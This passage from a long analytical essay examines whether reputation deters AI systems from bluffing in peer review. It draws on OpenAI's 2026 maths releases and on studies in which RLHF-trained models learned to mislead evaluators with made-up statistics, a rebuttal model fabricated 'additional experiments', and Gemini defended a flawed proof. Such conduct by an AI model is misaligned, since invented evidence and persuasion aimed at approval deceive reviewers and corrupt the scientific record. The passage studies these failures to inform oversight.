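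Knowing people's names can also make an exchange less honest, as the threats and attempted collusion after the ICLR 2026 leak showed. ICLR banned the offenders who belonged to its community and rejected their submissions. Even without threats, reviewers whose names are known may go easy on an author who could later review their work. Repeated dealings restrain a bluffing author only if the others involved are still willing to say the author is wrong.

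### Rare detection, uneven penalties and stubborn authors

For most bluffs, the chance of exposure may be too low for reputation to matter much. Lu and colleagues found that journals had retracted about 0.014% of biomedical papers in their database, and about half that share or less in other sciences. If 1% of biomedical papers depended on a deliberate falsehood, and every retraction exposed one, the chance of exposure would be 1.4%, a quarter of the chance needed in the worked example. The chance could be higher, because retraction rates were already rising quickly at the time and colleagues may notice a falsehood without a retraction. The 1% is also a guess, and could be far too high or too low.

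Lesser forms of exposure seem to hurt authors even less. *Self-correction in science* found that retraction cut a paper's citations to less than half in the following years, but notes that a failed replication has a much weaker effect, if any. Some scientists go on citing papers even after a retraction, and those who don't know about it can't hold it against the author. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* found that of 792 retracted papers with citations, 621 had gained at least one after the retraction. About 30% had more citations after it than before, though the count did not adjust for the length of each period. Earlier studies that Lu and colleagues cite suggest that at least half of the later citations to retracted work still accept its claims.

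A public record may make up for some of this, because people can later search it with tools that don't exist yet. An author who bluffs in a public thread today has to consider what a successor to Bianchi and colleagues' error checker might find in ten years. If it has a 50% chance of exposing the bluff then, the expected loss in the worked example is about 3.1 after discounting, which is enough to deter the bluff. This depends on authors thinking that far ahead and on someone running the search.

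Penalties also fall unevenly. A junior researcher with a long career ahead should fear exposure more than a colleague close to retirement, but has less reputation to lose. Azoulay and colleagues' results suggest that fraud costs eminent scientists more, which should deter them more if they are as likely to be caught as others. Collective penalties also reach people who did nothing wrong. When ICML rejected a paper because its reciprocal reviewer broke the rules, the reviewer's co-authors were penalized too. That may encourage co-authors to watch each other, but they could hardly have supervised a confidential review.

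A reviewer can infer less from reputation when the penalties for bluffing are uneven. If half of all authors would lose too much by bluffing and the other half would lose almost nothing, a reviewer who can't see the names doesn't know which kind wrote a reassuring reply. The reply is still some evidence that the work is sound, but much weaker evidence than if every author had a reputation to protect.

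Reputation may also make authors defend errors they would otherwise admit. Suppose an author learns that a published proof is wrong. Admitting the error would lower the author's reputation by 2 points. Denying it would lower it by 18 points if somebody later proved the error, which has a 10% chance of happening. The expected loss from denial is 1.8 points, so an author concerned only with reputation would deny the error. If admitting it did no damage, the author would do better to admit it, however small the chance of exposure.

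Lu and colleagues' findings suggest that admitting an error often does authors almost no harm, at least for the kinds of error they choose to report. Yet authors had reported the problem themselves in only 21.9% of the retractions. Many of the other authors may not have known about the error, and some may have expected a harsher response than they would have received. Nelson's quick public withdrawal of his claim about arithmetic is more encouraging.

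Admitting an error during review should be easier than admitting it years later, because nobody has built on the result yet. But admitting it can get the paper rejected, and if the reviewers don't know the author's name, the author gets no credit from them for being candid.

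## Which of these restraints reach an AI author

An AI system that replies to reviewers has no job, grants or collaborators to lose if someone catches it bluffing. Whether it has anything else to lose depends on who counts as the author. A developer trains a model and runs many copies of it, each of which might reply to one set of reviews. We could treat the copy, the model or the developer that submits the work as the author.

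| What makes honesty pay | Running copy | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It still exists when someone exposes the bluff | Rarely | Sometimes | Usually |
| It values its future | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Other people track its name | No | Only if the developer discloses it | Yes |
| Exposure is likely | Only during the exchange | Depends on who checks | Depends on who checks |
| One more reply is costly | No | No | Barely |

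A running copy of an AI model usually stops soon after it finishes its task and takes no memory into the next one. If an error it defended takes years to surface, the copy will no longer be running and will lose nothing, however likely exposure was.

A model lasts longer, but a developer that replaces its models quickly may retire one before anybody finds its mistakes. Around the start of August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from its model Astra. By 21 September it was announcing results from a newer model, which began training on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

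Nobody knows whether models value their futures in a way that would make a threat to their reputation matter to them. Even if they did, the threat might not help, because a model that cared about staying in use would have a reason to seek favourable verdicts, and to deny its errors whenever admitting them looked worse for it than denying them.

Reputation also helps reviewers predict how an author will behave, and a model's record could be a better guide than a person's. A model's copies share the same training, so if one copy bluffs about missing proof steps, the others probably will too in similar circumstances. Reviewers could learn a lot about the next reply from thousands of past ones, even if the model had no stake in its record. But they need to know which model wrote each reply. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, and International Business Times Australia's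 *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company disclosed neither the name of the model behind them nor the prompts.

The same release shows how a large volume of papers can lower the chance that an error is exposed. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, thought seven were relevant and found a Lean verification for only one. Another mathematician found even going through the abstracts overwhelming. A false step in a Lean proof is almost certain to be exposed, but Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version.

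The effort of fabrication is another restraint on human authors. If inventing a table takes effort worth half the gain from acceptance, a 2.8% chance of exposure is enough to deter the bluff in the earlier example, down from 5.6%. Effort adds almost no restraint for an AI author. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra's ten results cost about $2,000 in computing, and a one-page reply should cost far less than a proof.

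Honesty is also easier when the work takes little time. A human author with no time for a promised experiment may be tempted to invent the result, whereas an AI system with access to computers can often just run the experiment. It still has a motive to fabricate the result if the experiment would go against the paper.

### The developer's name in place of the author's

A developer meets most of the conditions that its model does not. It expects to be in business for years, and it needs customers, investors and researchers to believe its claims. Its name also leads people to read its work. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, dismissed some of the 722 manuscripts as AI rubbish and told reporters he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

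Public criticism has changed OpenAI's behaviour more than once. In October 2025 one of its managers posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, pointed out that the model had only found existing papers he had missed. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake. After mathematicians complained that two of Astra's results used other people's ideas without proper credit, OpenAI corrected its press release and told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the results' correctness. By October, one mathematician thought the papers he had looked at cited other authors better.

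In these cases outsiders knew the subject well enough to object within days. Reputation deters a developer, like a human author, only from bluffs it knows about, and the developer needs experts to find the others. A company representative estimated that about half of the October results were published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which relays a report by the website Retraction Watch.

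Developers also gain more from a favourable verdict than most authors do. The Leiden Declaration, which mathematicians began signing in June 2026, warns that AI developers have "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products can do (Geo News, *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, 2026). While a human author who bluffs gets a paper accepted, a developer might get headlines and investment, so *g* grows along with the value of the reputation at risk.

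Scale also weakens the restraint, because readers expect some mistakes from a system that writes thousands of replies and are more likely to judge its developer by how many come to light than by any single one. If a developer's systems send 1,000 false replies and each has a 1% chance of exposure, somebody will almost certainly expose at least one. If one exposure could ruin its reputation, the developer would have to be extremely careful.

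This gives the developer the strongest reason to remove the errors that outsiders would find. Suppose 35 of 700 results are flawed and outsiders would discover seven of them. If the developer catches only those seven before release, its record will show no errors even though it released 28 flawed results.

The October release also shows how hard it is to interpret a correction. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts in under 24 hours because a single wrong sign had undermined all of them. It revised another 14. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. The withdrawal is a sign that OpenAI keeps checking its work after publication if the audit found the error, but if outsiders found it, the withdrawal mainly shows that a famous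 name attracts scrutiny.

### An advisory group without a veto

Mathematicians criticised OpenAI's handling of the Navier–Stokes proof, and in September 2026 the company approached several of them about an external advisory board. They and the company agreed to create an independent body instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members, who include the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten, accept no payment for the work.

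*OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* (Rai, 2026) summarises OpenAI's description of AGMAI's remit, which includes reviewing new results, helping to assess their significance and advising on how to release them. Members may also criticise OpenAI in public. But NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes OpenAI's condition that the group will not advise it on "how to pace our internal progress on mathematics". AGMAI states on its website that it has no power to make decisions at any company, and that each company remains responsible for its own decisions. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) acknowledges that the companies can ignore the group's advice.

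Criticism from nine people this prominent could make a careless release more damaging to OpenAI. But AGMAI can't impose the direct penalty *K*, because it can't block a release. It also does little to raise the chance of exposure unless its members referee the results. According to press reports, the group had not endorsed the October manuscripts.

AGMAI published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a week before that release. OpenAI describes what it did in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds details from the repository.

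| AGMAI's advice | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use | Continued, and called such testing important |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls and that records changes | Used its own GitHub repository, promised to keep old versions public, and was exploring community-hosted alternatives |
| Name the model and publish the prompts | Did neither |
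| Summarise the model's reasoning for each result | Published ten summaries |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave statistics on attempts, out of roughly 4,000 problems |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Formalised about 42% of the main results |

OpenAI used some of the advice, but what it left out makes the model's record harder to judge. Because the model is unnamed, nobody can connect an error in these papers with its later work. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, and how many there were, so that outsiders can see more than its successes.

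### Rules that make a person answerable

Journals and conferences have mostly dealt with AI authors by refusing to recognise them. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, said in 2023 that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. The journal Nature adopted the same rule that year for the same reason. Under both rules, the author is still a person whose career is at stake.

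ICLR's 2026 rule that authors are responsible for a language model's output follows the same principle. Authors also had to disclose using one, and the conference rejected without review any paper that used one extensively without disclosing it. In the formula, that rejection is a direct penalty, *K*, which falls on a human.

The 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, was stricter. NeurIPS (2026) required humans to write the text and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. Its chairs ran 969 submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. They rejected 178 and requested evidence of compliance for another 123. The usual minimum detector score for rejection was 0.8, but it dropped to 0.5 for authors who had denied using AI or had not declared it, so a false declaration carried a greater risk of rejection than an honest one.

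To appeal, authors had to supply a version history showing the paper before the AI edits, after them and as submitted. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that humans had verified the final text. The chairs argued that AI-written submissions shift the burden of verification onto reviewers. The audit trail shifts some of that burden back to authors, much as the effort of inventing a table did. But the trail only shows who developed the argument, which can be wrong even if a careful human developed it.

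Such rules work best when the responsible person can check what the AI wrote. AGMAI treats a paper that a mathematician fully understands as an ordinary paper, which that person should submit to a journal and answer questions about in talks. It gives separate advice for proofs that nobody yet understands, such as formalising them and paying for the work needed to understand them. A researcher who signs such a proof risks their own career, but may be no better able than the reviewer to tell whether the system's replies are true.

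### Penalties, records and audits

One way a developer could replace reputation is to penalise the system in training whenever somebody later shows that a reply was false. The penalty doesn't require the model to remember the reply or care about its future. It doesn't affect the copy that bluffed, but it makes later versions less likely to produce similar replies.

Suppose a convincing reply earns a reward of 1, and the developer deducts 10 if checkers find that the reply is false. Bluffing about a type of flaw that checkers find 20% of the time earns an average of −1, so training discourages it. If they find the flaw only 2% of the time, bluffing earns an average of 0.8, so training would encourage the system to bluff about flaws that people rarely find.

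Deterring the second kind of bluff takes a penalty above 50, which would also discourage honest replies. If the system assigns a proof step an 80% chance of being valid, and a flaw there would be of the easier type to find, then with a penalty of 50 the average penalty for defending the step is 2, twice the reward. The system therefore does better to abandon a step that is probably sound, which lowers *a*, the rate at which replies rescue sound work. If flaws take years to surface, the penalty may also arrive too late to be useful, because the developer may have trained several newer models by then.

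Another replacement is a public record of one model's replies, with corrections attached, which gives readers a name whose errors they can track. OpenAI's repository does part of this for papers, but not for replies. If readers find no errors in 300 replies, and those replies are a fair sample, we can be 95% confident that the rate of errors that readers can find is below about 1%. If readers find only a fifth of all errors, the true rate could be as high as 5%. The record is also much less useful if the developer changes the model or publishes only the exchanges that went well.

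Random deep audits replace the chance of exposure. The developer, or preferably someone independent, picks a few replies at random and pays experts to check them much more thoroughly than a reviewer could. If auditors check 5% of replies and catch 80% of the false ones they examine, a false reply has a 4% chance of exposure, and a penalty of more than 25 times the gain from a bluff would deter bluffing. If auditors catch only 10% of the false replies involving subtle flaws, the penalty for those has to exceed 200 times the gain.

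The lottery prevents the developer from polishing only the work it expects people to inspect, and it gives a fairer estimate of the error rate than reader complaints. It also takes a lot of expert time. Five per cent of the October release would be about 36 manuscripts, and Hales's referees spent years on one proof and still could not certify it.

No penalty can deter an AI author from defending a flaw that no auditor, reader or trainer can find, because the chance of exposure is zero. A developer can partly get around this by planting flaws in the work, because it then knows which replies are false and can penalise every attempt to defend the planted flaws. But it can only plant kinds of flaw it already knows about, and a system that can tell planted flaws from natural ones could learn to be honest only about the planted ones.

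## Whether training on reviewers' verdicts rewards persuasion

A developer can penalise a false reply only after somebody has caught it. For most replies it will have nothing to go on except the reviewer's verdict, and the simplest way to train an AI author is to reward it whenever that verdict is favourable. The case against doing so has three premises:

- The developer rewards the AI author for the reviewer's final verdict, whether or not the verdict is correct.
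- The verdict responds to features of a reply other than its truth, such as confidence, length and specific detail.
- Where a flaw is hard to see, those features are cheaper to produce than a correct result.

If all of these hold, training will favour persuasive replies over correct work.

Training on reviewers' verdicts can reward persuasion even if nobody intends it to. Suppose an AI author writes a broken proof and, during training, tries two replies to a question about the broken step. In the first, it admits the error, and the reviewer rejects the proof. The second is a confident paragraph that persuades one reviewer in five. Training makes the better-rewarded kind of reply more common, so the system will write more confident paragraphs, even though most of them fail to persuade.

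The system can also earn more by producing better proofs in the first place. Suppose a share *s* of its works is sound, and reviewers end up accepting a share *t* of the sound works and a share *f* of the flawed ones. Its acceptance rate is

*st* + (1 − *s*)*f*.

If the system makes one more work in every hundred sound, this rate rises by *t* − *f* percentage points. If its replies get better at defending flawed work, so that *f* rises by one point, the rate rises by 1 − *s* points. With half the works sound, *t* at 90% and *f* at 30%, the extra sound work adds 0.6 points and the rise in *f* adds 0.5. Once *f* has reached 70%, the extra sound work adds only 0.2 points, while another one-point rise in *f* still adds 0.5. The incentive to produce sound work therefore weakens as more flawed work passes review. What the system learns also depends on how hard it is to improve persuasion relative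 to correctness.

### Ways the argument could fail

Instead of training on verdicts, a developer could reward proofs that pass a check in Lean, or plant flaws and reward the system for admitting them. But Lean can't check experiments, and a developer can select for favourable verdicts without any training, for example by having the system draft ten replies and sending the one most likely to satisfy the reviewer.

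Reviewers can also check replies, which lets them catch a broken derivation but seldom a false report of an experiment. Scores at ICLR tended to rise after replies that gave specific details, which can be false.

Another objection is that the truth is often easiest to defend. An author whose proof is sound can answer each question by looking at the proof, so the answers will be consistent. An author defending a flaw has to invent answers that fit together, and each new question is another chance to contradict an earlier answer.

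Finally, a system optimized only for good verdicts might get them by doing better research. *AI for Auto-Research* describes an automated workflow that ran more than 20 experiments overnight, removed unsupported claims from a draft and raised the draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5 through repeated review and revision. At least some of that effort went into the research itself. However, the survey also concludes that AI systems generally produce plausible research faster than they can show it is correct.

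### What training on approval did to evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested most of this argument at once, though on simpler work than research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train a model on people's opinions. People judge the model's outputs, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. The developer then trains the first model to score well with the reward model.

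In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained one version of the model with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward model based on general preferences from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the other task, the model wrote programs. In a pilot, evaluators had mostly run a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

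They then asked people to judge outputs the models produced before and after training. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version they were judging. The researchers knew the right answers and had an average of 34 tests for each program.

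| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely improved on either task.

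For programs, approval and reviewers' error rate rose by almost the same amount. Approving a wrong program raises both equally, but approving a correct one lowers the error rate. So if correctness stayed about the same, practically all the extra approvals went to wrong programs.

The evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending 558 seconds against 540 and writing slightly more tests. But these programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on the tests, which wrong programs often passed. In the question task, the trained model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

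Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the output was actually correct. Correctness then improved, and the outputs that were still wrong misled evaluators far less often. This shows that the models could have become better at the tasks, but they mostly became better at looking right when the reward was a proxy for human judgement.

These were small models from 2023, and the evaluators were not specialists and could not question the models. A referee with weeks to read a proof would catch more than someone with three minutes, although flaws in research can be much harder to find. The experiment is strong evidence that ordinary training can produce misleading work without anyone asking for it, but we can't infer much from it about how often that work would mislead a specialist.

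### Systems trained to write rebuttals

Researchers have also trained AI systems to answer reviewers. *Dancing in Chains* (He, Lyu and Fung, 2026) describes RebuttalAgent, which infers a reviewer's attitude, expertise and main concern, plans a strategy, and then writes the reply. To build it, the team trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 70,000 examples that larger models had written from published reviews and rebuttals.

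They then improved it by reinforcement learning, without using any reviewer's verdict as the reward. A copy of the model from the earlier training stage scored its attempts. The reward was based 30% on the quality of the analysis and strategy, 30% on the quality of the reply, 30% on the reply's difference from stock responses and 10% on correct formatting. The copy judged replies on their persuasiveness, clarity and correct use of evidence. Truth affected the reward only through the judgement of how correctly a reply used evidence, and only as far as the copy could recognise it.

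To evaluate the results, He and colleagues trained a reward model, Rebuttal-RM, to predict how people would rate a reply's attitude, clarity, persuasiveness and constructiveness. For human-written replies, they treated a later rise in the reviewer's score as a sign of high quality and then rated those replies by hand. Rebuttal-RM could therefore learn something about which replies lead reviewers to raise their scores, but its training data did not record whether the reviewers were right to raise them.

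In a side experiment, He and colleagues used Rebuttal-RM's scores as the training reward. Three experienced reviewers rated each system's replies to 100 comments.

| System | Rebuttal-RM's score | Human reviewers' score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 7.96 | 8.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.50 | 8.99 |
| RebuttalAgent | 9.42 | 9.57 |
| Version trained on Rebuttal-RM's scores | 9.45 | 8.96 |

The version trained on Rebuttal-RM's scores got the highest automatic score in the table, but people rated it no higher than GPT-4.1. It had probably learned to exploit the automatic scorer in ways that human reviewers did not like. Unlike the people in Wen and colleagues' experiment, who were fooled along with the reward model, these reviewers were not fooled, at least on the qualities they were rating. Neither the human nor the automatic scores measure whether the replies were true.

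In one example from *Dancing in Chains*, a reviewer asked how a paper's "canonical space", the reference shape its method uses, was chosen and whether the choice affected performance. RebuttalAgent replied that "we have conducted additional experiments", reported results, and referred the reviewer to "Section X.Y". The system writes text from a paper and its reviews and cannot run experiments, so it made up the results unless the paper already contained them. Comments that required new experiments had been removed from its training data to prevent this kind of fabrication. *Dancing in Chains* does warn authors to check everything the system writes, but it presents this reply as an improvement because the reply meets the reviewer's demand for evidence.

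In the other example, a reviewer asked whether an algorithm for analysing causes has to start again when somebody adds observed variables. A version trained without the reward for variety answered that it does, while the final version answered that it doesn't. At most one of these answers can be right about the same algorithm, but He and colleagues compare only their style, and prefer the final version's because it sounds less like a template.

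### Persuading people with many claims

An AI author might not need special training to persuade reviewers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared current AI systems with people who argue competitively or professionally. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

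The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they remained 4.1 points behind.

The debaters' disadvantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed. It normally sent 294-word messages almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The restriction also cut the checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved, and the number of accurate claims accounted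 for 75%.

The listeners were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with the listener's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. These correlations don't prove that adding false claims would change more minds, but they suggest that a persuader would lose little by adding them.

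The results carry over only partly to specialists judging technical work. A policy preference has no correct verdict, so the experiment measured how far people moved, not whether they moved towards the truth. The listeners were members of the public who had no paper to check. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among listeners who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 for those who knew less). But knowing about a policy is still far from the specialist knowledge that often lets a number theorist see at once that a claim about prime numbers is false.

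The difficulty of checking so many claims probably carries over best from author rebuttals to AI-written research. If an AI author makes 37 specific claims in reply to a reviewer and each takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes more than six hours. Even a specialist may check only a few and take the rest on trust.

The effects on opinion also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, usually about ten months later, the AI's average effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That fading helps little if the reviewer has to give a verdict within days of reading the reply.

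### Whether the truth is easier to defend

Consultancy experiments test this directly, because the researchers know the right answer and assign the advocate a side. In Michael, Mahdi and colleagues' *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they could not read. A consultant who had the story argued for the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. The consultant could show the judge short quotations that the software had verified, and the judge could ask questions for as many rounds as they liked, though extra rounds slightly lowered their score.

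| Consultant | Judge's accuracy when the consultant was right | When the consultant was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 88% | 60% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 87% | 80% |

The 88% follows from the other two figures for human consultants, assuming that exactly half of the consultants were right. Most of the human consultants were members of a university debating team. The comparison with GPT-4 is rough because the researchers collected the two sets of results over different periods and with partly different participants.

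Skilled human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time when they were wrong. Judges sided with them 2.2 times as often when they were right as when they were wrong, compared with 5.7 times for GPT-4. In the earlier example of a reviewer who had rejected 35 flawed works and 15 sound ones, a convincing reply justified changing the verdict only if this ratio exceeded about 2.3. GPT-4 would have been well above that threshold and the human consultants just below it.

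GPT-4 defended falsehoods badly, which seems to support the idea that the truth is easiest to defend. Michael and colleagues suspect that this was partly because its developer had trained it to be helpful and honest. If so, the truth might lose this advantage when a model is trained differently.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made AI consultants more persuasive with methods such as generating several arguments and keeping the best one. Judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive, and the consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more than those arguing for right ones. Khan and colleagues attribute this difference to RLHF, which had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones, leaving more room to improve at the latter. But judges became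 more accurate when two equally persuasive models argued against each other.

Selecting the most persuasive argument applies only mild pressure and doesn't change the model. A developer that trained on thousands of verdicts would apply far more pressure. The truth might still keep some of its advantage, since the human debaters were already skilled at deception and judges agreed with them much more often when they were right. But reviewers could still make too many harmful updates after such training, even if falsehoods remained much harder to defend than truths.

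A consultant who is wrong can also make a judge more confident. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested members of the public on factual claims about COVID-19. Among participants with mainstream scientific views who were wrong both before and after the exchange, confidence rose by 20.0% with a single AI consultant and by 9.9% when two AI systems debated. A similar rise in a referee's confidence would be harmful at a conference where the area chair gives more weight to confident reviews.

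### Whether more questions help

Michael and colleagues' results offer little support for the idea that judges do better the longer they question a consultant, as they should if false answers are hard to keep consistent. Judges questioned human consultants for four rounds on average but gained only about 0.01 bits of information per round, where one bit settles an even choice between two answers. The average is so low partly because it heavily penalises judges who became confident in the wrong answer. After the deduction for extra rounds, the average judge would have scored better by giving both answers equal odds at the start.

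Judges rarely made mistakes because they stopped too soon. Only 8% of the wrong verdicts came after a single round, while in 52% the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Careful questioning did extract such evidence in some other cases, so the choice of questions seems to have mattered more than their number. But the judges decided when to stop, and they may have continued longest on the cases they found hardest, so these records can't show what another round would have achieved.

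A referee has an advantage over these judges in being able to read the whole proof, whereas the judges couldn't read the story that contained the evidence. But the evidence may still be easy to miss if it is in one line among hundreds that look like it.

### An economist who already knew the flaw

*Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (Toda, 2026) describes such exchanges with a questioner who knew exactly where the flaw was. Toda, an economist at Emory University, asked several AI systems about four published papers, each with an error he had helped to identify or correct. The systems were checking other people's arguments and had no reward at stake.

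The most revealing case is a 1985 paper on asset bubbles by Jean Tirole, who later won a Nobel prize. In May 2026, Toda and a colleague published a counterexample to one of its propositions. In the faulty step, Tirole inferred that the interest rate must settle at a particular value when a certain quantity in the model shrinks to zero, but he had not ruled out that the rate could instead rise without limit while the economy's capital falls toward zero.

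At first, every system Toda tried judged the result correct or essentially correct. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash then defended the step through several rounds of questions. It appealed first to continuity and then to a stability condition that holds only near the model's resting point. After Toda explained that limitation, it argued that the model always moves in one direction, which would have been enough with one variable but not with the two in this model. When he described the exact case the proof had missed, it cited a standard assumption about production that did not exclude that case. Gemini conceded only after Toda uploaded the paper containing the correction.

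Each of those answers used a real idea from economics, but Toda wasn't persuaded because he already knew where the proof failed. A referee who only felt uneasy about the step might have accepted the appeal to continuity. Training the system on that referee's verdict would then have rewarded the answer.

Toda calls only Gemini's defences plausible but unfounded. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Refine, a commercial tool for checking papers, admitted the gap after a few challenges. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro said from the start that the printed proof was not fully rigorous, although it judged the result and the main argument correct. It conceded the real error after one question about the step. In two of the other papers it found the faulty argument without a hint, though it may have seen the published corrections in training.

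The concessions are hard to interpret, because Toda challenged the systems only where he knew the papers were wrong, and the language models in Kim and Khashabi's experiment often gave in to wrong challenges too. Counterexamples are better evidence. The proof in one paper assumed, in effect, that a sequence that never settles down must keep jumping by at least some fixed amount. When challenged, Gemini offered sin(√*t*), which swings between −1 and 1 for ever while the steps between successive values shrink towards zero. Anybody who knows some calculus can check this without trusting Gemini. For Tirole's proposition, ChatGPT eventually produced a counterexample different from the one Toda had published, with a complete proof.

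## What happened when experts refereed AI-written proofs and papers

Toda knew where each argument failed before he asked about it, but a referee of a new AI-written proof first has to find the flaw or establish that there isn't one. The most careful test of how experts handle this task is First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems problems they have solved but not yet published.

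### The first batch

In February 2026 the organisers of First Proof posted ten lemmas, smaller results from mathematicians' current research, and gave anyone a week to prove them. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that AI systems solved at least six. The organisers had planned a message board where mathematicians could discuss the answers, but no formal grading, and they found some of the solutions "nearly impossible to vet".

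OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from experts, the company thought at least five of the attempts were likely correct. One proof it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

Many of the first-batch solutions came from some kind of uncontrolled exchange. OpenAI's researchers sometimes asked their model to refine or clarify its reasoning. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* cites reporting that several submissions seemed to come from week-long dialogues checked by mathematicians, although the rules barred human mathematical help. A mathematician who asks "are you sure about step four?" may be exposing a flaw or telling the system where to look for a better argument, and the finished proof doesn't show which.

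### The second batch

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe a much stricter test. They collected ten new problems with human proofs of up to eight pages, and ran four publicly available systems themselves. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call commercial models many times and have them check each other's work. Teams from Zurich and Aarhus, from UCLA, and from Princeton built the harnesses. Each system received the problems once and had 24 hours to return finished papers.

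Thirty mathematicians, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days in June to referee the results. Two or three of them read each paper without knowing which system had written it. They could choose from four grades:

- essentially flawless, if they had only stylistic objections
- minor revisions, if a few errors were easy to correct
- major revisions, if the strategy might work but fixing the flaw would take significant effort
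- reject, if the strategy was not clearly salvageable

Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The organisers told them to imagine that a mathematician in the field had corrected the error. The revision was minor if the referee would trust the correction without checking it. A correct and comprehensible proof had to receive at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations.

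The editors turned the referees' reports into one decision for each of the 39 papers, and published the reports and the systems' logs.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA's harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Princeton's harness | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

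The first two grades counted as a pass, so 17 papers passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing answer. ProofCouncil passed on six problems. Castelvecchi (2026) gives the same figure in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, while Howlett gives six or seven because some answers were close to the line between minor and major revisions. A technical failure also left ProofCouncil without an answer to problem 6. It might otherwise have passed on seven, since its main model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, solved that problem on its own.

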